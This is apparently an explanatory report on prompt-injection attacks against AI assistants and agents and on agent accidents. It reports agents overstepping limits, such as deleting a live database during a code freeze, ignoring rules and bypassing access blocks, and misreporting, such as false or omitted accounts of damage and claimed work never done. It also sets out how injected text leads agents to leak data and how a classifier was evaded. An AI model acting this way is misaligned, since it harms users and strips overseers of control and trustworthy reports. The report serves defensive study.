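The results for Copilot were weaker. The researchers put instructions in a comment inside a software package. When a programmer opened the package, Copilot could include that comment in the text it used to make suggestions. The attack worked in small examples, but much less well inside larger applications. Still, a stranger could use it to influence a code assistant without touching its training data, a possibility that the Copilot users in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study had largely overlooked.

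Greshake and colleagues showed that attackers could plant instructions in web pages that a model reads, but didn't measure how often this worked. The change in who might be the attacker mattered more than any success rate. If only users can attack, a company can make them log in and ban those who misbehave. That doesn't help when the attacker wrote a web page and the user is the victim, so a developer has to ask who wrote each piece of text that the model will read.

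In a 1 March 2023 note on the Bing Chat attack, Willison called letting chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

### How companies answered the first leaks

Further demonstrations followed within months, on widely used products. In April 2023, Roman Samoilenko showed that ChatGPT could leak a conversation through an image. A website added hidden instructions to text that a visitor copied, and the visitor pasted both into ChatGPT. The instructions made ChatGPT display an image from the attacker's server and include private text in the image's web address. The browser loads images automatically, so the attacker's server received the text without the user clicking.

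In May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how ChatGPT plugins could leak a user's email. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, one plugin fetched it. Instructions on the page made ChatGPT use a second plugin to retrieve the user's latest email. ChatGPT then summarised the email, added the summary to a web address, and had the first plugin open that address. In *Prompt Injection POC*, Joseph Thacker (2023) considered the demonstration especially clear because it used popular plugins, and because someone who can read a person's email can often take over their other accounts. Rehberger publicly asked OpenAI why no human had to approve the steps.

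Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes ChatGPT as a "confused deputy", an established security term for a program tricked into misusing its authority. For a developer adding tools, this comparison is more useful than SQL injection because it draws attention to the program's permissions, which the developer can change, whereas the SQL comparison suggests looking for a way to clean the text.

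When OpenAI released function calling in June 2023, it publicly advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before taking actions with real consequences, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Willison noticed that the announcement acknowledged the risk but didn't use the term "prompt injection". Asking the user would have interrupted Rehberger's attack if it had also been required before reading email and opening web addresses. The advice about trusted tools was less clear, because an email plugin can work correctly and still return a message from an attacker.

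OpenAI was much slower to deal with leaks through images. In a December 2023 interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison said people had asked OpenAI several times to stop ChatGPT from loading images from outside servers, but the company didn't see this as an issue. Later that month, OpenAI added a check before ChatGPT's website displayed an image. Willison thought the fix "half-baked" because it didn't yet cover the iPhone app and an attacker might find a way to disguise the data.

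When Google gave its Bard chatbot access to users' documents, it had already restricted Bard to loading images from Google's own addresses. Researchers hid instructions in a shared Google Doc that told Bard to leak earlier parts of a conversation. Google lets customers run small programs at its addresses, so the researchers used one to collect the data. Google fixed the vulnerability after they reported it.

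Writer.com, which sold an AI writing service to businesses, at first rejected a similar report. Kai Greshake and the security company PromptArmor found that hidden text on a web page could make the service leak a customer's private documents. They reported this to Writer, with a video, on 29 November 2023. On 5 December, Writer replied that it did not consider this a security issue, because real customer accounts could not access any website. Willison thought Writer responded this way because people find the attack hard to understand, even when it is clearly explained. By 18 December, the leak appeared to be fixed.

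These companies all eventually restricted where data could go, at least in part. The restrictions closed known routes for leaks, but the models would still follow a stranger's instructions.

### Why builders carried on

Many early applications were low-risk, and Willison recognised this from the start. In the September 2022 post, he asked whether anyone should care if a user typed something malicious and privately received a weird answer. He later praised Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, for building on this idea. Honeycomb used an LLM to turn a customer's plain-English question into a database query. Phillip Carter of Honeycomb explained that the model's output couldn't destroy anything, that users could undo it, and that it would never trigger an alert to staff. Honeycomb's developers had accepted that the model might be subverted and had limited the consequences.

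That reasoning doesn't apply to an assistant with access to private email, which many developers, including Willison, wanted to build. Willison had already named his Marvin. Any email that Marvin read might contain instructions to forward password reset links. Willison told RedMonk that Marvin would have to wait until someone could make it safe, but that a developer who had never heard of prompt injection might build such an assistant without waiting.

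Small audiences are a weaker explanation. AutoGPT was new and its users were mostly experimenting, but ChatGPT had reached more than 100 million users soon after its launch, as Greshake and colleagues noted. Although only some of them used plugins, OpenAI could hardly have assumed that nobody would bother to attack ChatGPT.

The lack of known victims is more persuasive. In December 2023 Willison said that demonstrations of prompt injection were everywhere but, as far as he knew, nobody had lost money to a real attack. A month later, the delivery company DPD turned off its customer service bot after customers got it to swear. The Economist called this "annoying rather than costly" in an article that Willison (2025) quotes in *Why AI systems might never be secure*. A developer who looked only at past incidents would have found little reason to delay a product.

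Some developers hoped that better models would solve the problem. Willison found that people who knew a lot about AI often proposed training a model to spot attacks. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that solving prompt injection completely would need "a whole new paradigm" and that LLMs might never be suitable for some purposes. He still expected artificially generated training data to help. But Perez and Ribeiro had already found that more capable models were easier to hijack. This is probably because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's, unless it has learned whose to ignore.

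People often confused prompt injection with jailbreaking, and this affected which defences they chose. In September 2022, one of Schneier's readers rightly predicted that prompt filters would lead to an endless arms race, but proposed a separate network to judge whether GPT-3's output was ethical. Such a network might have stopped the Twitter bot's threats, but it would probably not have stopped Marvin from forwarding an email, because forwarding an email is ethical when the right person asks. In December 2023, Meta released a set of safety tools called Purple Llama with a 27-page guide for developers, which mentioned prompt injection once and defined it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. Willison told RedMonk that some people took warnings about prompt injection as a demand to censor models.

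But confusion can't explain why the largest companies released tools for models, because they knew they had no complete defence against prompt injection. Altman evidently understood the problem, and OpenAI's advice on function calling described sensible precautions. Willison had also spoken to people at Anthropic who were aware of it.

Low stakes and the absence of victims seem to best explain the early products, while confusion probably mattered more among developers new to LLMs. The evidence is thin because much of it comes from Willison, a critic describing what other people believed. Carter's account is a rare case of a builder explaining the decision directly. Willison expected developers to take prompt injection seriously only after an attack that made headlines.

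## What did attacks on agent products teach developers?

By 2025, developers could use products that gave a model access to their code, email and cloud accounts, and security researchers had begun to attack those products. Between May 2025 and September 2026, the researchers disclosed a series of flaws, several of which developers argued about in public. Many of the researchers worked for companies that sell protection for AI systems, so they had a commercial reason to make their findings sound alarming.

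### A public issue, a private repository and a pull request

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. It also offers an open-source MCP server that lets an LLM application read and change a user's repositories. On 26 May 2025, two researchers at a Zurich security company showed how a stranger could use this connection to get at private code. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) emphasises that the attack needs no bug in GitHub's server. It needs only four permissions, each of which a sensible developer might grant:

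1. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. Open-source projects rely on this to hear about bugs.
2. The owner lets an agent read the issues. Sorting bug reports is tedious, so it is an obvious job for an agent.
3. The owner gives the agent an access token, a kind of password for programs, that also covers private repositories. The owner is allowed to see them, and the agent works for the owner.
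4. The agent can open a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. A coding agent that couldn't propose changes would be much less useful.

Together, these permissions let a stranger read private code. The stranger writes an issue that contains instructions, and an agent with the owner's token reads it. The agent then copies private data into a public pull request.

GitHub would allow each step of this attack, because every request comes from an account with permission to make it. Its access rules determine whether an account may read a file, but not who prompted the agent to read it. Removing either of two permissions would have stopped the attack. With a token for the public repository only, the agent would have had nothing private to leak, and without the ability to publish, it would have had nowhere to put the data. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta"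 for the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

Invariant Labs tried the attack with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus model in the Claude Desktop application. The test used demonstration repositories, so no real user lost anything. The agent published the names of private repositories, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each action. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* noted that developers could avoid the attack by checking what they approved. The researchers suspected that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but they gave no figures.

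The researchers argued that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching its server. They recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need, and also promoted their own company's monitoring tools. In August, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks a common type of leak, but a scanner for credentials would probably not detect someone's salary.

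### Whose fault was it?

In the Hacker News thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, developers disagreed about whether this was an attack at all. One didn't "really get the attack", because anyone who gives an LLM a credential should expect it to do whatever the credential allows. Another complained that about 80% of the vulnerability reports at their job were long-winded ways of saying that an attacker who takes over a system can do whatever the system was authorised to do. Others replied that this was a confused deputy, a term Embrace The Red had applied to ChatGPT's plugins in 2023. The attacker had no access to the private repository and was not the person who had granted the LLM access.

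Several commenters blamed the owner for creating such a powerful token. GitHub offers tokens limited to particular repositories, but other developers found them hard to set up. One imagined a user looking at 20 or 30 settings, giving up, and making a token with access to everything. Two people replied that they had done this. Another developer could not find settings that covered their own repositories but excluded those of organisations they belonged to. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* also describes a single broad token as the typical setup, though Docker was writing as a vendor.

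Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers, joined the discussion and partly agreed with the critics about tokens. But he said people want general agents that they don't have to give access to one repository at a time. One developer had created a second GitHub account because Google's coding agent, Jules, asked for access to all of the developer's repositories. The second account could reach only the ones Jules needed. Someone else then pointed out a settings page that would have limited Jules's access in the same way.

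Some of the proposed fixes were familiar from 2022. One commenter thought it would be enough to label the text of an issue and tell the model never to treat it as a prompt. Another pointed out that companies were now promoting agents that read an issue and do what it asks. Such an agent can't ignore instructions in issues, because it is designed to follow them.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

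Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. It is closer to a chatbot than to a coding agent, but it retrieves private material without the user choosing each document. Although only employees can open it, outsiders can influence it because anyone can send an employee an email, which Copilot may retrieve later when answering a question.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security used such an email to make Copilot leak confidential data. The employee had to ask Copilot a question, but didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The browser sent the data out automatically when it displayed Copilot's answer.

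Microsoft had tried to prevent this by using a classifier to detect prompt injection, removing links to outside websites, and restricting where the browser could load images from. The researchers got past all three defenses. Ravia argues that the attack is inherently hard for a classifier to detect because the email could pass for instructions to its human recipient.

Ravia also compares Copilot to a type of Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges, no matter who starts it. A user who isn't allowed to read a protected file may be able to trick such a program into reading it for them. Similarly, an outsider who emailed the company wasn't allowed to read its files, but Copilot was.

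Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it about five months later. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said that five months was very long for such a fix, and that it took that long partly because Aim had to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain this new type of flaw. The fix required no action from customers, and Microsoft said that none had been affected. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, also records no use of it outside research.

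Gruss told Fortune that every Fortune 500 company he knew of was "terrified" of putting agents into production. He was selling protection against such attacks, so his claim is weak evidence of what those companies believed.

Developers on Hacker News were less impressed. In a copy of their discussion on the reader site frontpage, several objected to the term "zero-click" because someone had to ask Copilot a question. Others replied that the term refers to interaction with the malicious content, and that asking questions is how people normally use Copilot. One commenter said they had seen similar attacks on nearly every major AI application over the previous two years. Willison (2025) also considered EchoLeak a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

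Another commenter found the researchers' technical vocabulary slightly pretentious for an attack that was still a variation on telling a model to ignore its instructions. Willison replied that this was "the entire problem", because nobody knew how to fix it.

The comparison with SQL injection came up again when one developer argued that forcing a model's output into a strict format could give nearly the same protection as the standard defences against SQL injection. Willison objected that an instruction to email confidential files to an attacker can still fit the format.

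One participant was annoyed that Microsoft's public notice didn't explain how the company had fixed the problem or tested the fix, so outsiders had to trust that it worked.

### A harmful prompt in an official update

In July 2025, a hacker added a prompt to Amazon Q, an AI assistant for the Visual Studio Code editor. The prompt told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then included the prompt in a public release, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Users had trusted the official update.

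*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains how the prompt got there. AWS had given too much access to a GitHub token in the system that builds the extension. The hacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included that code. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped it from running. The hacker told 404 Media that the code was "designed to be defective" as a warning, SC Media reported. Nobody is known to have lost data, but unlike the attacks on GitHub's server and Microsoft's Copilot, this one put code on users' computers.

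AWS cancelled the credentials, removed the code and released a new version, but it was slower to explain what had happened. On 23 July, it described a code change that someone had "attempted" and said that users had not been affected. In the current version of the notice, updated two days later, AWS acknowledges that it distributed the malicious code. The hacker had wanted to find out whether Amazon would own up, and McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, concluded that AWS had not.

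Many commenters on Slashdot's *Hacker Slips Malicious 'Wiping' Command Into Amazon's Q AI Coding Assistant* saw the incident as an ordinary failure by a careless company. They considered it a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software that victims get from a supplier they trust. One wrote that this was how a child would imagine such an attack working, "except it turns out that it actually does."

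Others blamed the users, saying that no real developer would use such a tool or that experts should review an assistant's work. But code review would not have stopped a prompt that told the agent to delete things directly.

Another commenter worried more about someone building destructive instructions into a model during training, where they would be harder to find. This old fear of data poisoning persisted even though this hacker had needed only a prompt.

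Some developers planned to change how they worked. One was considering a separate computer for development, with a different account for each client, because supply-chain attacks were becoming more common. Another already treated their work machine as the least trustworthy one they had.

### Commands that ran without asking

A permission prompt helps only if it appears at the right time. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responded to blog posts by Embrace The Red about prompt injection in two AWS coding products. The products could run some commands for finding and searching files without asking the user, which a malicious file could exploit. Such commands mostly just read files, so someone might understandably consider them safe.

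AWS pointed out that the attack required an open chat session and intentional access to the malicious file. Normal use can easily meet these conditions, because people use coding agents to work on files, including files that strangers wrote. Invisible characters could sometimes hide the commands, so a developer who read the file first might not notice them.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes how Amazon Q's supporting software could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files, a flaw that was disclosed in June 2026 and involved no prompt injection. For example, an attacker could have hidden such commands in a fake coding test for job applicants and used them to steal the developer's cloud credentials. The security company Wiz found the flaw. AWS heard about it on 20 April and released a fix on 12 May, according to SC Media.

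SC Media wrote that the commands ran without the user's consent, whereas AWS noted that the user first had to mark the project as trusted. Both may be true, because a developer who trusts a project in order to work on it might not realise that this also lets it run commands on their computer.

### A plugin that could change after approval

Developers can add plugins to a coding agent, and these plugins may include tools, instructions and ordinary code. A plugin's author might later replace a harmless version with a malicious one. A plugin marketplace can guard against this by "pinning" the plugin to an exact version, so that the agent installs only code that someone has checked. Careful developers take the same precaution with other software.

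On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that pinning a plugin's version could fail to protect users of four popular coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, whoever controlled a plugin's repository, whether its author or someone who had stolen the author's account, could therefore swap in different code, and no marketplace could prevent it. AIR's claim that the vulnerability affected millions of agents appears to refer to how many people used these products, not to how many an attacker had reached.

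AIR had told the companies in June. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), Anthropic released a fix for Claude Code that month but didn't mention it in the release notes. OpenAI fixed Codex and listed the change publicly. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI, which it was retiring for most users. AIR had reported no fix for Copilot, and when Digital Matters checked GitHub's list of changes in late September, it found no sign of one. Developers who used Anthropic's release notes to decide when to update would not have known that the June update mattered.

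Some of the public reaction was mockery. *2 Shell 2 Furious* is a satirical timeline of vulnerabilities with "Shell" in their names, from Shellshock in 2014 to several from the autumn of 2026. It includes Plugin4Shell and jokes that a zero-click attack was not as bad as the disclosure's "lame URL". The author was tired of how security companies promoted the flaws, but didn't deny that the flaws were real.

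### What developers began to distrust

The clearest lesson developers stated was that whoever writes the text an agent reads may be able to control the agent. One participant in the GitHub thread wrote that if an LLM sees text from an untrusted source, you should assume the source can make it write anything. If the LLM's output can trigger tools, the source can use those tools too. Another, who builds agents, assumes that anyone who can reach an agent can reach everything it has access to.

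This goes further than OpenAI's 2023 advice, which told developers to use information only from trusted tools. Invariant Labs had earlier described "tool poisoning", where a malicious tool gives the model instructions, for instance in the tool's description. Avoiding suspicious tools would prevent that, but not the GitHub attack, in which GitHub's own server correctly delivered a stranger's message.

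By October 2026, the list of things to distrust was much longer. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) listed repository files, plugins, suggested packages and skills (instructions that teach an agent a particular task). Trent thought developers underestimate the risk when they think of an agent as a trusted co-pilot, and recommended treating it as untrusted code that an adversary can steer.

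The other lesson was that agents can act with their users' privileges. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private data because it worked through the user's account. Trent makes the same point about coding agents in general, which inherit whatever access the developer has. That can include passwords, cloud credentials and the code of several clients, which are often on a developer's computer.

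In the GitHub thread, one commenter thought that as agents took over more of employees' work, they would need about as much access as employees have. The commenter argued that companies already manage employees who can be tricked, and that an agent could ask a "boss" LLM for temporary access. Another argued that the comparison fails because people differ and can learn from attacks, while many companies use the same few models, so an attack that works at one company will usually work at another. An attacker can also try hundreds of versions of an attack, because the model starts each conversation afresh. This second commenter preferred to give a customer service agent access only to the customer whose case it was handling.

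These discussions differ from those of September 2022, when a Hackaday reader called prompt injection fairly harmless. In 2025, even many of the sceptics assumed that a hijacked agent could do whatever its credentials allowed, and argued instead about whether this was news and who was to blame. But the 2025 commenters were different people from those in 2022, and some had apparently always thought this way about software.

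### Were these attacks really new?

These disclosures had produced no known victims. Researchers had staged the attacks on GitHub's server and Microsoft's Copilot, and the harmful code in Amazon Q had failed. The lack of known victims is a good reason not to treat each disclosure as a disaster, but it is weaker evidence that agents were safe, because the researchers reported the flaws to the companies, which fixed several of them before publication.

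Sceptics also said that the attacks needed careless users. In the GitHub thread, one called the claims "over-blown", because the owner had to give the agent a powerful token, tell it to read strangers' issues and let it publish the results without checking. Another noted that the owner had to turn off the confirmation requests, despite a prominent warning. The objection is reasonable for the GitHub case, though broad tokens were common. It doesn't apply to Microsoft's Copilot, where Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack.

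The objection that these were ordinary software flaws is partly right as well:

| Case | What the user had to do | Did a model have to follow a stranger's text? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Give the agent broad access and approve its actions | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask a question | Yes |
| Amazon Q update | Install an official release | Yes, but only after a conventional break-in |
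| Amazon Q and Kiro commands | Have the agent work with a malicious file | Yes |
| Amazon Q configuration files | Trust a project | No |
| Plugin4Shell | Use a pinned plugin | No |

Even a model that perfectly distinguished instructions from data would not have prevented the last two. AWS and the makers of the four coding agents had to fix the conventional software around the model. A developer thinking only about prompt injection would have missed these risks, but anyone who saw the agent as a program with its user's privileges had reason to worry about all six.

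The sceptics and the researchers disagreed more about how new the problem was than about what to do. One sceptic in the GitHub thread compared it to a build server, which runs a project's automated tests. If the server's token covers private repositories, a malicious change to the test instructions could leak their contents too, and nobody would blame the server. The remedy in both cases is a narrower token. Another sceptic thought least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires, was obvious to anyone with experience, but that "a whole new generation" would have to learn it. Invariant Labs had also recommended it.

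## What do developers who run agents report going wrong?

Developers who complain about their own agents mostly describe accidents, with no attacker involved. An agent deletes files, edits code that its user wanted left alone, or reads a file of passwords. In the best-known case, an agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, the same month as the attack on Amazon Q.

### The deleted database

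Replit is an online platform where people can build and host applications by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He was "vibe coding", which SFist (2025) describes as an unstructured, intuition-led approach to writing code. By the eighth day he had complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", but he still seemed positive about the product, according to Tom's Hardware.

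Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, an order that Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze". On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent generated text saying that it had "panicked" and calling the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". It also wrongly stated that nobody could recover the data. News reports repeated the confession, but a model's account of its own actions is just more generated text and is often wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran agents through rebuilt versions of real incidents. The agent did damage in 136 of the sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 77 of those its final message omitted or denied the damage.

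Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* records that Replit recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised. A few days later, the company released a new version that SaaStr thought addressed many of the problems.

Lemkin blamed the tool, asking on X how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". The Stack, a technology news site, faulted him for apparently believing the agent when Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. SaaStr later asked whether vibe coding without a developer was ready for paid apps that hold customers' data.

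Developers who answered similar complaints on Reddit often pointed to a missing precaution. *Impossible to hide secret* (Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) quotes one who told the victim of another deletion that they "shouldn't have had 30,000 lines of code in something not backed up". After an agent tried to delete someone's home folder, another developer advised always running agents in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. A third, replying to a complaint about exposed credentials, recommended separate credentials for development and the live site.

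The complaint about access fits Lemkin's case better than the complaint about backups does. Replit could restore the data, but the agent could still change the live database during Lemkin's freeze. The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, so it worked only as long as the model followed it.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation. The incident reportedly happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database, so the researchers built an offline project with the same fault. A user asked the agent to fix a broken search during a code freeze. The project's documentation stated that the tests and the live site used the same database. Running the tests rebuilt a table in that database, which wiped 1,206 records. In a second copy of the project, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the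 shared database and in none of 15 sessions with the separate one.

The researchers had to guess how the original deletion happened, since Replit's logs are private. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also asked for permission and deleted nothing in this test, though each had only three attempts. Still, the experiment supports the developers who blamed access, because separating the databases prevented the loss without making any model better at following instructions.

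### What Reddit users complained about

The Replit deletion is one of 446 Reddit posts that Akhond and colleagues examined. They were studying code editors and coding agents built around LLMs, such as Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They downloaded 15.4 million posts and comments from 46 Reddit forums, published between January 2023 and March 2026, and narrowed them in two steps:

1. An LLM looked for posts about security or privacy problems with these tools. The researchers wanted it to miss as little as possible, so it passed many irrelevant posts, and it left 3,801 candidates.
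2. Two researchers read every candidate separately. They agreed on 3,775 of them, settled the rest by discussion, and kept 446.

The filter seems to have missed little. The researchers read 300 posts that it had rejected and found none that belonged in the study.

Of the 446 posts, 297 concerned security and 194 concerned privacy, with 45 in both groups. The security posts covered these problems, and some posts count in more than one row:

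| Problem | Share of security posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised file operations | 43.1% | Codex deleted project files |
| Harm to running systems, and general worries | 23.9% | Replit's agent deleted a live database |
| Unsafe code | 18.2% | Cursor wrote code that contained spam |
| Ignored rules | 16.5% | Claude Code saved changes to a project's history without asking, against its settings |
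| Connected tools and plugins | 4.7% | A malicious MCP server sent harmful instructions |

Destructive actions on files, mostly deletions, made up 28.3% of the security posts, or about 84. Bad code, one of the main worries about Copilot when it only made suggestions, accounted for less than a fifth.

Many users had given the tool a rule and expected it to work like a setting. One asked for an analysis with "no code changes allowed" and found that the agent began editing anyway about half the time. Others had used actual settings. One listed files in `.cursorignore`, which is supposed to keep Cursor away from them, but Cursor edited them another way. Akhond and colleagues reproduced a similar complaint about Copilot, in which a user had blocked its access to a file of passwords and keys. After two rounds of debugging a database connection, Copilot read the file and tried to change it.

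Prompt injection accounted for 2.7% of the security posts, or about eight, and at least one of those was passing on news of the Amazon Q case. More than eight posts were probably about attackers, because the posts on connected tools include some about malicious servers, and another 15.5% raised general worries, such as how to stop someone "infecting" Claude Code. But even if every post in those two groups was about an attacker, the total would be about 23%, less than the share about destructive actions alone.

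The privacy posts were more often about uncertainty than about a known leak. In 45.9% of them, users couldn't tell what a tool collected, kept or used for training, or what an employer could see. Tools that opened private data without permission were the subject of 23.7%. One user described Cursor searching for a database password after determining that it needed one. Of the privacy posts, 15.5% were about data that a company kept or exposed, 11.9% about data collected or sent without authorisation, and 8.8% about information crossing between projects or users.

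The professionals Klemmer and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 protected company secrets by not pasting them into a chatbot. That precaution did not protect these users, because the tool found the secrets itself.

Akhond and colleagues also found 1,318 comments that offered practical advice. The most common suggestion was to configure the tool more securely, for example by restricting its permissions (345 comments). The next most common were checking its code by hand (239), using version control so that developers can undo changes (232), and keeping sensitive files away from it (143). Fewer comments suggested sandboxing (105) or running a model on one's own computer (94).

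Much of this advice predates LLMs. Unlike manual checking, version control can recover a file that an agent has deleted, provided the developer had committed the file and the agent didn't also damage the history. A sandbox can contain the damage, but fewer than one in ten of the comments recommended one.

### 547 failures on GitHub

Users report problems in more detail on GitHub than on Reddit because they are writing for the people who maintain the tool. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools. Three LLMs voted on which issues described safety failures, and people then checked the 789 that passed and kept 547. The researchers rated 326 of these high or critical in severity, and in 170 the user lost data.

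In one report, a developer had told an agent "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then falsely stated that it had reversed the change. Another developer asked Claude Code to set up a database for only 35 megabytes of data. It chose a service that cost $375 a month, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400.

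More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software, both of which require it to change things.

Al Hasan and Biswas compared these reports with 185 research papers on failures of AI-generated code, published between 2020 and 2025:

| Problem | GitHub issues | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | 2 |
| Destroying data or code | 134 | 0 |
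| Getting around access limits | 100 | 0 |
| Claiming work it had not done | 86 | 0 |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Inventing software packages that don't exist | 1 | 6 |
| Violating copyright | 1 | 10 |

The problems at the top of the table can occur only with an agent that can act, while those at the bottom can occur even when a model only writes code. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that researchers have concentrated on the risks of older code-completion tools. That is plausible, but their method exaggerates the contrast, because they kept only papers that mainly studied code generation and most agent products were less than a year old when their search ended. They also warn against comparing the two columns as frequencies, since the columns count different things.

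The study also can't show whether accidents outnumber attacks, because Al Hasan and Biswas defined a safety failure as unintended harm during ordinary use, which excludes attacks.

### OpenClaw

Attackers feature more in discussions of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) trace its history in *ASTELD*. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It ran on the owner's computer, took requests through WhatsApp, and carried them out by running commands and changing files. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. Within the next four days, 60,000 more GitHub users starred (bookmarked) the project. By 3 March it had about 250,000 stars, more than any other software project on the site.

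People had several reasons to discuss its security. Anyone who could send a text message could use it, including people who had never managed a server. It had access to private data, received strangers' messages and could send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". It also had a marketplace where people could publish skills without prior review. An early audit by Koi Security found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, and later reports raised the total to 1,184. By April, public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories.

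Wang and colleagues also describe an accident. A safety director at Meta had told their own AI assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. When the conversation grew too long, the software shortened it and lost that instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

Two members of the team behind the Reddit study also examined OpenClaw. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and kept 162 about security. They also read 358 issues that carried a security label on OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept the 180 that described a concrete problem. They counted 521 weaknesses across the two sets and sorted them by type using CWE numbers.

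Poor access control was the largest group in the OpenClaw data, at 35.3%. Exposure of sensitive information made up 18.4%, injection 16.7%, and unsafe skills, plugins and other outside code 11.7%. Injection's share was much larger than the 2.7% for prompt injection in the study of coding tools, but the two figures aren't comparable. The OpenClaw figure includes ordinary failures to check input, which were more typical of the GitHub issues, and one report could count several times.

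The categories also mix accidents with openings for attack. "Access" includes control panels that owners had left open to the internet, where strangers could find them. It also includes a case where a user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, then found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Some posts described what might happen rather than what had happened. The paper's title comes from one of these, which warned that a malicious email, webpage or document could make the assistant leak data or run commands.

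OpenClaw users gave different advice from users of coding tools. Of 543 suggestions, 27% were to give the assistant less access, for example through a GitHub token that could only propose changes. Another 17% were to isolate it, and only 10% were about human approval and control. This may be because OpenClaw often ran while nobody was watching. One user woke up to find that it had repeated a failing task for six hours and used about two million tokens.

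### What complaints cannot count

None of these studies can estimate how often agents go wrong, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. If users ran a million sessions a day and an agent wrongly deleted something in one of every 10,000, there would be 100 deletions a day. That would be enough to fill a forum with complaints, although most users would never see a deletion.

Readers can't use these studies to rank products by safety either. Cursor appeared in about a third of the Reddit posts that named a tool, but it was also the most discussed tool, with about 24,000 posts in all. Visual Studio Code had nearly as many posts and far fewer complaints. Akhond and colleagues attribute this partly to its AI features coming from separate extensions. Most of the GitHub failures also came from a few busy projects such as Claude Code.

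People are also more likely to report problems that are easy to see or make a good story. A deleted project is obvious and upsetting, and many users will post about a famous case that happened to someone else. Companies may deal with their own accidents privately. Akhond and colleagues say their counts reflect what people discussed, not how common each vulnerability was.

### Accidents or attacks?

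The researchers who demonstrated attacks on GitHub's MCP server and Microsoft 365 Copilot began by imagining an adversary, whereas users who complain on Reddit start from something that went wrong. These two kinds of evidence overlap little in Wang and colleagues' catalogue of incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused real harm. Of those 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker.

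Perhaps users overlook attacks. A stolen password still works for its owner, so a victim may never find out or may blame something else. The malicious OpenClaw skills support this view, because their number became clear only after a security company's audit. One Reddit user described a skill "quietly grabbing" developers' cloud credentials. The small number of posts about prompt injection is therefore poor evidence that it rarely happens.

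However, users did discuss attackers when the danger was well known, as it was with OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues also looked at company investigations, security advisories and reports of attack campaigns, not just complaints. They counted ten attack campaigns separately from the 72 incidents. Including them would give 20 attacks and 62 accidents, so accidents would still be about three times as common.

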